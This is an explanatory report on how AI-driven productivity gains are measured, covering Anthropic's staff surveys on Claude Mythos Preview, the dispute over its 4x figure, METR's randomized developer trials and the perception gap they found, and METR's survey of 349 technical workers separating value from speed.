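| Average | Result | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2x | The uplift of the person in the middle |
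| Geometric mean | 2.6x | A shared uplift, if people's guesses miss it by random factors |
| Arithmetic mean | 3.4x | The rise in total output, if everyone would produce the same amount without AI |
| Harmonic mean | 2.2x | The speed-up of a chain of work, if every person's step took equally long before AI |

The arithmetic mean suits people who work independently. If each of the five would produce 10 units without AI, they produce 13, 15, 20, 40 and 80 units with it. Their total rises from 50 to 168, or 3.4x, and one person produces nearly half of the 168.

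The harmonic mean suits people who depend on one another's work. Suppose a project passes from one researcher to the next, and each step took 10 days before AI. The steps now take 7.7, 6.7, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 days. The project takes about 23 days, down from 50, so it runs only 2.2 times as fast. The person with the 8x uplift saves almost nine days, but the two slowest steps still take 14. Even if that person became infinitely fast, the project would take almost 22 days.

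The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five answers. It gives equal weight to equal ratios, so answers of 8x and 2x average to 4x. This makes sense if everyone's true uplift is about the same and people are as likely to guess double the right number as half of it. It would not correct a bias that most respondents share, such as a tendency to remember the tasks that went well.

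In the Mythos Preview poll, the median and the geometric mean were both around 4x. This suggests that the answers were roughly balanced in ratio terms, with about as many people at 2x or below as at 8x or above. The arithmetic mean was higher than the geometric mean and the harmonic mean was lower, but the size of the differences depends on the spread of the answers, which Anthropic described only as wide. If about a third of respondents were outside the range from 2x to 8x, and the answers followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the arithmetic mean would be about 5.1x and the harmonic mean about 3.1x.

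Anthropic's choice therefore avoids the inflated result that a few very large answers can produce. But people in the company move to where they are needed, some steps happen in parallel, and a few bottlenecks may set the pace for everyone, so the company resembles neither five independent workers nor a single chain. To estimate the company's uplift, one would need to know who is waiting on whose work, which no average of individual answers can show.

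The choice of average also complicates comparisons over time. The 4x for Mythos Preview is 59% higher than the 2.52x for Opus 4.6, but this may understate the increase, because the 4x is a geometric mean and the 2.52x is an arithmetic mean, which is always at least as large for the same data. The median reported uplift doubled from 2x to 4x, though the two medians come from different groups of people, one of 16 and the other of 130.

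### The dispute over 4x

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research quickly challenged the figure in the April card. His best guess for serial labor acceleration (how much faster the whole workforce would have to work to match the benefit of its AI) was about 1.55x, and his guess for research engineering alone was 1.75x. He stressed that he had little confidence in these numbers. He also thought that reasonably well-informed Anthropic employees who had considered the question in some detail would put the figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

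The two figures could both be right if they measure different things. Suppose coding takes up half of a researcher's week, and AI makes it 4x faster but doesn't help with the other half. She then finishes the same week's work only 1.6x as fast. If the respondents were thinking of the speedup on tasks where AI helps, their answers would be compatible with Greenblatt's estimate.

This explanation fits the April account, in which Anthropic wrote about individual tasks. It fits the June account poorly, because respondents were supposed to estimate their output on projects. If researchers really complete their usual projects four times as fast, or complete four times as many, Greenblatt's figure is much too low. The disagreement depends largely on how the 130 respondents understood the question.

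Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a much lower estimate in a podcast interview in February 2026. He said that coding models provided a total speed-up of perhaps 15% to 20%, compared with about 5% six months earlier. In the same month, Anthropic published the mean gain of 152% for Opus 4.6. Amodei was not necessarily contradicting his staff, since he was presumably estimating the effect on the company's overall progress. But the numbers are easy to confuse because "speed-up" and "productivity" have similar meanings in ordinary speech.

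Greenblatt objected to the lack of detail as much as to the number. Anthropic's published figure, on a natural reading, implied a radical acceleration, but outsiders could not tell what the figure meant or how seriously the company took it. Greenblatt considered the survey roughly the only direct public evidence of how much Mythos Preview was accelerating research.

Greenblatt asked Anthropic to publish the question and how long people spent answering it, and to say so if it regarded the survey as a low-effort exercise. He also wanted the company and senior people such as co-founder Jared Kaplan to give their own estimates of a precisely defined quantity. He thought this dispute was unusually easy to make progress on because better evidence could change minds on both sides. A much higher uplift would shorten his own forecasts, and he guessed that some people at Anthropic would lengthen theirs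 if uplift was lower than they thought.

Anthropic soon published some of the further survey details Greenblatt wanted in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, and he added a note to his post thanking the company. The card also contained a fuller set of staff opinions on what Mythos Preview could do. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, summarized them as a nearly even split on whether the model would manage ambiguous week-long tasks. These views are compatible with a large gain in output if a person still directs and checks the work.

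In the June essay, Anthropic said it expected that the true uplift in March had been "somewhat lower" than 4x. It still found it plausible that a significant fraction of technical staff were doing their core work multiple times faster than they could without AI. That claim is considerably weaker than a median of 4x, since it could be true if, say, a third of the staff worked 2.5 times as fast and the rest gained much less.

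### Reasons to think the answers are too high

Some of the evidence for exaggeration comes from Anthropic. During the first weeks of internal use, staff made several specific claims that Mythos Preview had independently delivered a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contributions were real, but smaller than first thought or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, reconstructing the full timeline made it harder to say who deserved the credit.

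Anthropic noted that it checked only positive claims, so it could not have found contributions that staff overlooked. Still, these claims were about particular pieces of work that others could inspect. Staff estimates of how much they would have produced in total without AI are much harder to check, and there is little reason to expect them to be more accurate.

The poll's timing may have increased the error. Anthropic conducted it in March and published the system card in April, when the model was still new to its staff. People who have just received a better model probably think first of the tasks that used to fill their week and now take minutes. They may take longer to notice that the week has filled up with other tasks, which the model does not speed up. A few months later, the same people might give a lower number for the same model.

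METR questioned how well staff in the Opus 4.6 survey could judge their own uplift, and the same doubts apply to this poll. Having 130 respondents in March makes chance a much smaller problem, but a larger sample does not correct an error that most respondents share.

If staff exaggerated how much more they produce, correcting the survey figure downwards would strengthen Anthropic's April argument that AI had not doubled the pace of progress, but it would weaken the June essay, which used the survey as evidence that AI was already accelerating development.

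None of these arguments produces a reliable correction. Anthropic's "somewhat lower" could mean 3.5x or 2.5x. Greenblatt's 1.55x is an informed guess about a different quantity, so it doesn't measure the survey's error. He had guessed about 1.3x for Opus 4.5, whose users reported a median of 2x. He and the staff therefore agree that Mythos Preview helped considerably more than Opus 4.5, but disagree about how much either model helped.

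### One company's staff and one company's model

In all four surveys, Anthropic asked its own staff about its own models. It warned in the August study that the results probably did not apply to other organizations, because many of its employees were early adopters. METR surveyed a wider group of technical workers and described its survey as larger and more detailed than Anthropic's.

Anthropic published its August 2025 questionnaire partly so that others could adapt it. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta asked their research staff the same question, with the same baseline and the same kind of average, the answers could show whether one company is gaining much more from AI than another. Greenblatt would like a third party to conduct such surveys and standardize them across companies. Even Anthropic's own results from different surveys are hard to compare, because an answer of 4x in March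 2026 would have counted only as "more than 100%" in August 2025.

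## Controlled trials and the gap between felt and measured speed

An engineer who says she produces four times as much with AI is comparing her output with her own estimate of what she would have produced without it. A randomized controlled trial replaces that estimate with a measurement for some of her tasks. Researchers randomly allow or forbid AI on each task, then compare how long the tasks take. Because the assignment is random, the two groups of tasks should be about equally hard, so a large difference in time probably comes from the AI.

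In early 2025, METR ran a controlled trial of how AI affects people's working speed and also asked the participants how much they thought AI had changed theirs. On average, they thought AI had made them faster, but it had slowed them down.

### Sixteen developers on their own projects

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR recruited 16 open-source developers, who worked on projects they already knew well. On average, they had five years of experience with their project and had made 1,500 changes to it. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards for contributions.

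Each developer listed real work that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split long jobs into pieces of about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomized the tasks. Because developers chose the tasks before anyone knew whether AI would be available, they couldn't fill the AI side with tasks they would never have done by hand.

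When METR allowed AI, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. METR paid them $150 an hour. The developers recorded their screens and logged the time they worked on each task, including time spent on any corrections after a colleague's review.

They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. METR had also asked outside experts to predict the result.

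| | Change in time when AI is allowed | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less | 1.64x |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less | 1.61x |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less | 1.32x |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less | 1.25x |
| Measured | 19% more | 0.84x |

The confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the true slowdown could have been tiny or severe. Even the low end is far from the 20% saving that the developers estimated. They made that estimate after many hours of using the tools, and it had hardly changed from their forecast.

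### How METR calculated the slowdown

Simply dividing one average time by the other gives a larger slowdown of 34%. But by chance, the AI side got slightly harder tasks. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 minutes for the others. METR corrected for this with a regression:

log T = α + β · AI + δ · log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if METR allowed AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. The coefficient β compares times with and without AI allowed, for tasks with the same forecast. Because the equation uses logarithms, e^β is the ratio of the two times. β was about 0.17, and e^0.17 is about 1.19, so tasks took about 19% longer when AI was allowed.

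The developers logged their own task times, and METR checked these logs against the screen recordings. For the tasks where it had both, the logs gave a slowdown of 24% and the recordings gave 25%. So the developers knew quite well how long their tasks had taken, but they were wrong about how long the same tasks would have taken without AI, which is what an output survey asks people to estimate.

The developers' forecasts were still partly accurate. Forecast and actual times correlated at about 0.6. Developers also ranked tasks roughly correctly by how much AI would help, though they overestimated the benefit overall. METR found no slowdown on tasks where they predicted that AI would cut the time by a third or more, and larger slowdowns on tasks where they expected less help. If staff at AI companies make the same kind of error, their surveys would be more reliable for comparing kinds of work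 than for estimating the size of the uplift.

### Why people might not notice

The perception gap is the difference between the uplift people report and the uplift measured for the same work. METR investigated 21 factors that might explain why AI slowed the developers down, but it was not trying to explain why they failed to notice.

The study found evidence for five causes of the slowdown. The developers knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. The projects were large and complicated. AI output was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. The models also lacked unwritten knowledge about the code, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay. The fifth cause was the perception gap, since people who wrongly believe a tool saves time will keep using it.

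One common explanation for the gap is that waiting for an AI feels less like work than typing does. One developer said he went on Twitter while waiting. The trial wasn't designed to test this explanation, but its data limit how much of the gap waiting could account for. If a set of tasks would take 100 minutes without AI, the trial's results imply that developers would take 119 minutes with AI and think they had taken 80. They would be overlooking 39 minutes, a third of their working time. In the recordings that METR labelled, waiting for AI took up about 4% of the time, or roughly 5 of the 119 minutes. Even if developers also overlooked all the time they spent reviewing and cleaning up AI output, another 9%, most of the gap would remain.

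Work may also feel faster when it is easier. Some developers told METR that their tasks took less effort with AI, while another noticed no difference. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor, and METR thought it unlikely that they did so only because they had misjudged their speed. METR considered whether the slowdown occurred because developers accepted slower work that was easier, but called the evidence unclear. It did not test whether developers who found work easier with AI also overestimated their speed more. Such a test might be possible, because METR had asked developers to rate the effort of every task from 1 to 5.

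METR also did not test how hard it is to imagine the work without AI. Its developers had an advantage over most survey respondents because they had just done similar tasks without AI. But nobody did the same task both ways, so a developer who took two hours with AI still had to guess whether he would have needed one hour or three without it. People who find this hard may fall back on what they believed beforehand, which would explain why the estimate afterwards was so close to the forecast.

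Another untested possibility is that people remember the best cases. One developer estimated that AI had saved him three hours of work with Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when someone saves or shares code. Another lost at least an hour on AI code that he then threw away. A large saving may be easier to remember than several minutes of extra checking on each of ten other tasks. METR conducted its exit interviews between one day and about six weeks after a developer's last task, so some developers had weeks to forget the routine parts.

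Finally, developers may have done more on the tasks where they had AI, then mistaken the extra output for extra speed. With AI, they wrote 47% more code relative to the task's forecast length, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and more code can just mean wordier code. Developers who said AI had expanded their tasks were slowed down less than the others. METR took this as evidence against expanded tasks as the cause of the slowdown, though the evidence relied on developers' own reports. METR didn't examine whether expanded tasks contributed to the perception gap.

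### What carries over to AI companies

Becker and colleagues concluded that the gap shows the importance of field experiments with robust outcome measures, rather than expert forecasts or developer surveys alone. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to monitor AI companies by surveying their staff. If experienced people can get the direction of an effect wrong just after experiencing it, a confident answer from an AI company's engineer is weak evidence on its own.

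The trial doesn't show that AI slows down the engineer too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is several generations older than the models in Anthropic's 2026 surveys. METR also expected AI to help more on new projects and in unfamiliar code. AI researchers work on both new experiments and large existing systems, so the trial resembles only part of their work.

Inexperience with the tools is another difference, but the trial provides limited evidence that it explains the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but AI slowed them about as much as it slowed the newcomers. Excluding each developer's first eight AI-allowed tasks also made little difference to the result. METR's original analysis showed a speedup on tasks where the developer had more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, but this was based on one person. After publication, a second developer told METR that he had understated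 his experience, and adding his tasks to the group reduced its estimated speedup from roughly 25% to roughly zero. These subgroups are too small to establish whether experience matters, and 50 hours is little compared with a year of daily work with coding agents.

The size of the gap is even less transferable than the slowdown. Two ways of using it to correct the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview give different results. The first treats the gap as a ratio. The developers believed their speed was 1.25x when it was 0.84x, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5, and dividing 4x by 1.5 gives 2.7x. The second treats the gap as a difference of 39 percentage points in working time. An uplift of 4x means 75% less time, so the corrected saving would be 36%, or an uplift of 1.6x.

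The trial doesn't show which calculation is right, and both assume, perhaps wrongly, that people misjudge large effects in the same way as small ones. When AI changes the time a task takes by a fifth, a modest error can make a slowdown look like a speedup, or the reverse. When AI cuts a day's work to an hour, people are unlikely to mistake that for a slowdown, but they could easily confuse a 4x speedup with an 8x one. The trial is a reason to widen the range around a survey result and to suspect that the true value is lower, but it doesn't provide a correction factor for different people using different models.

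### The second trial

In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR called its result a snapshot of early-2025 AI but considered the method a promising way to get early warning of automated AI research. It began a larger trial that August. METR (2026) explained on February 24 why this trial had stopped giving a reliable answer.

The new trial had 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. They submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR again randomized each task after the developer had described it, but paid $50 an hour, a third of the previous rate.

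| Developers | Estimated change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 in the first trial | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more | 0.84x |
| 10 who returned for the second trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.22x |
| 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04x |

Both new estimates point to a speedup, but both intervals are also consistent with no effect. The estimated speedup was smaller for the new developers, which is surprising because METR had expected smaller and newer projects to benefit more from AI. However, the intervals overlap so much that the difference may be chance. Comparing the returning developers with the original 16 is also risky, because the six who didn't return may have differed from those who did.

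METR thought the numbers were probably too low because the developers who expected the most from AI were the most likely to be missing. More developers were now refusing to do half their work without AI, even for pay. One from the first trial said he was torn because he wanted to help but liked using AI. Another compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

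Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20 hours by hand.

A few missing tasks can hide much of the uplift. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 4 hours without AI. With AI, seven take 3.8 hours and three take 0.4 hours.

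| | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten tasks | 40 | 27.8 | 1.44x |
| The seven tasks with little gain | 28 | 26.6 | 1.05x |

If the developer submits only those seven, even a perfectly randomized trial will measure an uplift of about 1.05x. That result is correct for the tasks in the trial but much too low for the developer's work as a whole, because randomization can't correct for the tasks that people don't submit.

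This argument has limits. METR noted that these effects seemed to involve only a minority of developers and tasks, and some of the missing tasks may be ones nobody would do without AI. METR considered its estimates a likely lower bound for the participating developers, but could not say how much higher the true figure was.

The lower pay also worsened the selection effect, though METR attributed the effect mainly to developers' rising expectations of AI. If both trials had paid the same, it would have been easier to tell how much developers' refusals were due to AI and how much to the pay.

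### Losing track of time

Even for the tasks that developers submitted, it was no longer obvious how long each one took. In early 2025, developers usually worked with an AI assistant on one task at a time, but with newer tools such as Claude Code, they can leave an agent working on one task and switch to another.

Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes giving instructions to an AI agent and checking the result, and the agent works on its own for 50 minutes in between. If she logs the full hour, the AI looks slow, although she spent those 50 minutes on something else. If she logs 10 minutes, she leaves out the time lost switching between tasks and any time she spent checking on the agent while it worked. Several developers told METR that they had difficulty reporting their time in such cases. METR thought this problem was less damaging than the selection effects, but listed it among the reasons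 for distrusting the data.

Some developers said that the quality of their code, or the number of tests they wrote, depended on whether they had AI. Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one completed none of his tasks without it. If developers abandon the hardest tasks when they can't use AI, the tasks they finish will make working without AI look faster than it is.

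METR believed that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. Its *Progress Report December - February* (2026) said the new data "suggests that more recent AI models cause material acceleration". The estimates alone hardly support such a firm statement, and in its February account METR called them very weak evidence for the size of the increase. METR based its belief partly on conversations with participants, and its first trial had shown how misleading participants' impressions can be.

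Refusing to work without AI is better evidence of a speedup than an opinion is, because it costs the developer money, but it doesn't prove that AI is faster. Most developers in the first trial kept using Cursor after it had slowed them down, so some of the refusals may reflect how much more pleasant the work is with AI. METR's account doesn't give the average speedup that the new participants believed AI gave them, so the early-2025 gap between felt and measured speed can't be compared with one for newer models.

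METR listed questionnaires among six alternatives to its trial and thought that carefully chosen questions, together with studies of how people spend their time, could produce useful signals. It has since surveyed 349 technical workers.

### Could an AI company run a trial on its own staff?

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses three randomized trials, one each at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company. Each company gave a random group of its developers an early coding assistant that suggested code completions. Across 4,867 developers, access raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points (a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%). Becker and colleagues caution that such counts can rise without a gain in productivity if people split their work into smaller tasks.

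Google, which develops its own frontier models, also ran a trial in 2024 to measure how much AI speeds up its engineers. According to a newsletter summary, Engineering Enablement's *How much does AI impact development speed?*, nearly 100 engineers took part and the estimated gain in speed was about 21%. They worked on a set task with three AI features already in use at Google, so the trial did not measure AI research or the effect of an unreleased model. No AI company appears to have published a randomized trial that measured both.

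There are good reasons a company might not want to run a controlled trial. Microsoft and Accenture only had to delay giving some of their staff a new tool. A frontier developer would have to take away tools its researchers use all day, perhaps for half of their tasks, while racing competitors.

The researchers might also, like METR's volunteers, withhold their most AI-dependent tasks from random assignment. An employer could require them to submit every task, but would find it harder to make them try equally hard with and without AI. After a year of delegating code to agents, they may also have lost some of their skill at writing it. They would then work more slowly without AI than they used to, and the trial would overstate how much speed AI had added.

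Research tasks are harder to separate than bug fixes. A project may last for weeks and depend on several colleagues. If a researcher works without AI but uses code that a colleague's agent wrote, she still benefits from AI. She may also lose time because the code wasn't written for people to read. Forbidding AI for a whole team would reduce this contamination, but a company has far fewer teams than tasks, so the trial would have fewer comparisons.

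A few hundred tasks can be enough if the effect is large. METR's first trial used 246 tasks and estimated the ratio of times to within about 17% in either direction. With the same precision, a company that measured a 2x uplift would get an interval from about 1.7x to 2.3x, which would easily rule out 4x. This precision is optimistic for research, because projects vary more in length than two-hour coding jobs. Still, timing a few hundred well-chosen tasks could be more informative than collecting another few hundred survey responses.

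A bigger problem is how long a trial takes. METR collected the data for its first trial over about five months. Anthropic polled its staff about Mythos Preview in March 2026 and had a stronger model by June, so a trial as long as METR's could end after the company has moved on to the next model.

METR has suggested shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and experiments that give everyone fixed tasks. A recent trial in India, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, combines some of these features. Its registry entry describes a one-day study at a large IT services firm, which ran in July and August 2026. Employees work for two blocks of three and a half hours, with seven programming tasks in each. The tasks add features to an internal application whose code was never published online, and the researchers grade the results with tests that participants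 can't see. Participants can't withhold tasks, and the hidden tests make it harder to pass off unfinished work as fast work. However, the design is less realistic than METR's trial, because a day of set tasks excludes the long projects and familiar code that made that trial informative.

METR seems to have moved towards other methods. Its *Notes*, a list of its less formal research up to November 16, 2026, includes studies of agent transcripts and public records of discoveries, but no further trial of developer productivity.

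A company could run a trial without taking AI away from anyone by randomizing access to a new internal model while everyone keeps the old one. If it already plans to introduce the model gradually, it could choose by lot which teams get it first. This would measure only the improvement over the previous model, so finding the total uplift would require multiplying the results from several generations. If one model makes staff 1.5x as productive as they were without AI, and the next makes them 1.4x as productive as they were with the first, the total is 2.1x, provided that both trials cover similar work. The 1.5x figure is now the harder one to measure, because it requires people to work without AI.

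## A larger survey that separates value from speed

A trial can measure how long a task takes with AI, but AI also helps by changing which tasks people do. From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly outside the AI companies, about both effects. It asked in three ways how much AI had raised the value of their work, asked separately about their speed, and compared the answers.

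METR defined value broadly, as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". METR thinks value is much closer than speed to what an AI company needs to know, but harder for respondents to estimate. No other published survey of AI's effect on technical work appears to have defined the quantity so carefully.

### Who answered

The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had programmed for 12 years, used AI for programming for 19 months, and used AI agents for seven months. Half regularly used Claude Code.

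METR found most participants through GitHub, university and conference directories, X, and its own staff and their professional contacts. This is a convenience sample, meaning METR asked people who were easy to reach instead of choosing people at random. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, though the rate was far higher among its staff and their contacts. METR paid about 70% of participants, on average $200 each.

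With such a low response rate, a small group of enthusiasts can determine the result. Suppose METR emails 1,000 people, and 100 of them gain 3x from AI while the other 900 gain 1.3x. If 10% of the first group and 1% of the second reply, METR gets 19 answers, a response rate of 1.9%. Ten of the 19 answers are 3x, so the median is 3x, although 90% of the people emailed gain only 1.3x. People who dislike AI could distort the result in the other direction. METR considered selection bias plausible, because people who finish a long survey may have thought a lot about the topic or have unusual views on it. Payment probably attracted some people with less interest in AI, but it can't have removed the problem.

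### Four questions about one month's work

Suppose AI doubles the value of what a researcher delivers in a month. The table lists paraphrases of METR's four main questions and how she should answer each one.

| Question | Consistent answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Months: how long would you have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's? | 2 months | Without AI, she delivers half as much value per month |
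| Copies: how many people just like you, but without AI, would your team need to replace you? | 2 or slightly more | Several people have to coordinate |
| Fraction: what share of the value would you have delivered without AI? | One half | This is the reciprocal of 2 |
| Speed: how much longer would your tasks have taken without AI? | 2x or more | The tasks may include some that only AI made worth doing |

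When answering the months question, a respondent can imagine doing different work without AI, as long as it is equally valuable, but the speed question doesn't allow this. The academic who built a small website with AI would therefore answer 3.9x to the speed question but only slightly more than one month to the months question. The copies question is a one-person version of Greenblatt's parallel labor acceleration, in which a larger workforce replaces the AI.

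METR used three value questions partly because people differed on which they found most intuitive. The results were broadly similar when METR counted only each person's answer to their preferred question.

### What the respondents reported

| Quantity | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Value uplift around March 2026, by question | 1.4x to 2x |
| Speed uplift around March 2026 | 3x |
| Value uplift in March 2025, from memory | 1.3x |
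| Value uplift in March 2026, same wording | 2x |
| Value uplift in March 2027, forecast | 2.5x |

As METR had expected, people reported a larger gain in speed than in value. This fits its theory of task substitution. METR was surprised that the gap wasn't larger, because it had expected many cases like the academic's website. The 3x figure can also shift if METR removes a few more or fewer doubtful responses, while most of its main findings hardly change.

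The difference between speed and value affects how these results compare with Anthropic's. In March 2026, Anthropic's research staff reported an uplift of about 4x from Claude Mythos Preview, which makes METR's 2x for value look low. But if Anthropic's staff were thinking of speed, as METR suspects, their 4x is better compared with METR's 3x for speed. The remaining gap could easily come from the stronger model or from the kind of people who work at Anthropic.

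METR designed the fraction question so that its answers would be roughly the reciprocals of the answers to the months question, but found a meaningful discrepancy. For example, someone who would need two months to match last month's work should say that half the value would remain. If she says 71%, her answer implies an uplift of only 1.4x rather than 2x.

But she could give both answers without contradicting herself. Suppose she completes four pieces of work in a month with AI, worth 40, 30, 20 and 10 points. Without AI, all four would take her two months. If she had only one month, she would do the two most valuable pieces and keep 70 of the 100 points. She can truthfully answer "two months" and "70%" because the work AI adds is worth less than the work she would have done anyway. METR did not propose this explanation, and it would only explain cases where the fraction question gives the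 lower uplift. Still, even a careful question about value may have more than one correct answer.

METR also expected larger answers to the copies question than to the months question, because two people rarely accomplish twice as much as one, but it found no clear sign of this. Respondents may have pictured their copies dividing up the work without needing to coordinate. Or they may have rounded to whole numbers, since hiring 1.4 people sounds odd.

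### What agreement between answers can prove

Answers to the value questions were moderately correlated, so people who reported a large gain on one tended to report large gains on the others. This is evidence against random guessing, but much weaker evidence that the gains are real, because correlation does not reveal an error that everyone shares. If all 349 people had doubled their true uplift on every question, the correlations would be the same as if they had answered accurately.

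The three answers are also less independent than separate measurements would be. METR noted that respondents could guess that it would compare their answers and take this into account when answering. Someone who has just answered "two months" can calculate the matching fraction, a half, without thinking about her work again.

METR used the same kind of comparison to remove unreliable responses. It gave each of its 359 original respondents points for suspicious answers and excluded the 10 with more than five points. These are some of its criteria:

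| Sign of a problem | One point | Two points |
|---|---|---|
| Months and copies differ by a factor of | 3 or more | 10 or more |
| Months and the reciprocal of the fraction differ by a factor of | 2 or more | 4 or more |
| Value uplift falls between 2025 and 2026 by a factor of | 1.1 or more | 2 or more |
| Shares of working time add up to at least | 150% | 300% |
| Payment demanded for giving up AI exceeds salary by a factor of | 5 or more | 20 or more |

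The filter is lenient, since a person could answer "two months" and "five copies" without getting a point. About two thirds of respondents still had at least one suspicious answer, and by far the most common problem was an impossible division of working time. Some of these people may have misread the question or counted overlapping activities twice. But dividing up a working week is much easier than imagining a month without AI, so errors in the first are a reason to doubt answers to the second.

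The filter also counts some unusual but self-consistent beliefs as mistakes. Suppose someone reports a value uplift of 4x in 2025 and 2x in 2026, and forecasts 1x for 2027. METR compares each pair of years, and every comparison shows a fall of at least a factor of two, which adds up to six points. METR would exclude this person even if their other answers were flawless. Meanwhile, someone whose true uplift is 1.5x could answer "three months", "three copies" and "one third" and get no points.

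With only 10 exclusions, the filter can't have changed the medians much. It can remove careless respondents, but a person who is wrong in the same way on every question will pass.

METR had already seen such an error in its early-2025 trial, where developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The median uplift that survey respondents remembered for March 2025, 1.3x, roughly matches what those developers believed. METR mentioned this match as a sign that the survey captured what people typically believe, but it doesn't show that those beliefs are accurate. The developers in the trial worked on large projects that they knew unusually well, however, so AI may really have helped the survey's respondents in March 2025.

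Comparisons with other research don't show how large the error is. METR observed that surveys have tended to show larger productivity gains than experiments, but most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, when the models were better. The only study METR knew of that had collected both kinds of data from the same people on the same measure was its own trial.

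### How much pay would people give up?

Economists often ask what people would sacrifice for something because they distrust what people say it is worth. METR asked about willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which a person would give something up. From the answers, it calculated that the median respondent would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month.

We can compare this with the claimed uplift by assuming that a worker's pay equals the value she produces. If AI multiplies that value by U, losing access to AI would cost her a share of 1 − 1/U of her pay, which is 50% for an uplift of 2x and 29% for 1.4x. The median sacrifice therefore almost exactly matches the loss implied by the lowest of METR's three value estimates.

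The fit is probably a coincidence. Most employees' pay does not fall by half if they produce half as much for a month, because their employer bears the loss. An employee on a fixed salary might give up 29% of it because she dislikes writing code by hand, or because she doesn't want to fall behind colleagues who still have AI. Neither reason is strong evidence of how much more valuable AI makes her work.

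METR did not have reliable salaries either. It had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate each person's base pay from their employer and location, and checked only some of the estimates. If the estimate was $150,000 for someone who earns $100,000, giving up 29% of the estimate would mean giving up 43.5% of their real pay. The answers also varied widely, and some people valued their AI tools at more than their estimated wage. METR called the evidence weak, although it saw broad consistency between the averages.

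Actual choices are more convincing than hypothetical ones. In the second trial by METR (2026), for example, some developers refused to do half their paid work without AI. But actual choices, too, may reflect how pleasant AI makes the work.

METR suggested three ways to improve the salary question. Researchers could take AI tools away from some randomly chosen respondents for a month. People who know this might happen have a reason to name a price they would actually accept. Researchers could also ask employers, who receive most of the benefit, how much they would need to be paid to give up AI tools. And they could ask respondents to price other tools, such as the internet or a calendar. If people would also give up 29% of their salary to keep their calendar, the figure for AI would mean very little.

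### Seven people who claimed tenfold gains

Seven respondents reported a gain of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. METR examined their answers closely, and for two of them it could also look at public results of their work. It was confident that both had overstated the gain, or at least that such a large increase in value was not visible from outside. It was suspicious of two other respondents' claims because they did not match its sense of what AI agents can do.

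One person did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work. METR suspected that the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. It had too little information to judge the remaining two.

METR therefore confirmed none of the seven claims. Seven people out of 349 have little effect on the medians, but their responses show the limits of checking answers against each other, because each person had given at least two answers that pointed to an enormous gain. METR could identify the overstatements only by looking at the work. METR also thought respondents in general might have given lower numbers if they had thought for longer. Many complained that the survey was tiring, which may have discouraged them from doing so.

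### Why METR's own staff gave the lowest answers

Reported gains were higher among people who used AI more, had more experience with it, or worked at startups. This could mean that AI helps heavy users more, or that people who believe in its benefits use it more. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group it examined.

METR weakly favoured the explanation that its staff knew its early-2025 trial had found a gap between felt and measured speed, and had adjusted their estimates to be more accurate. But it said they might have overcorrected. Either way, the result suggests that respondents' answers depend on what they have read about AI's effects as well as on their own experience of using AI.

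METR also considered whether its staff did different kinds of work, or had fewer chances to move to tasks where AI adds a lot of value. In an earlier analysis of transcripts, METR estimated that Claude Code made seven of its technical staff about 1.5 to 13 times faster on the tasks they used it for in January 2026, so AI was clearly useful for part of their work. But the analysis left out everything they did without AI, and its author regarded the figures as a soft upper limit on the true uplift, so they are compatible with small gains in value.

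The difference in response rates is another possible explanation, which METR did not list. Its staff were far more likely to take part than the people it emailed, so the staff who responded probably included many with no strong views on AI. If enthusiasts were overrepresented among the other respondents, METR's staff would have given lower answers even if they were no better at judging their own work. A survey at another organization with a similarly high response rate, but less knowledge of METR's research, could help distinguish between these explanations.

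### Repeats and uses since May 2026

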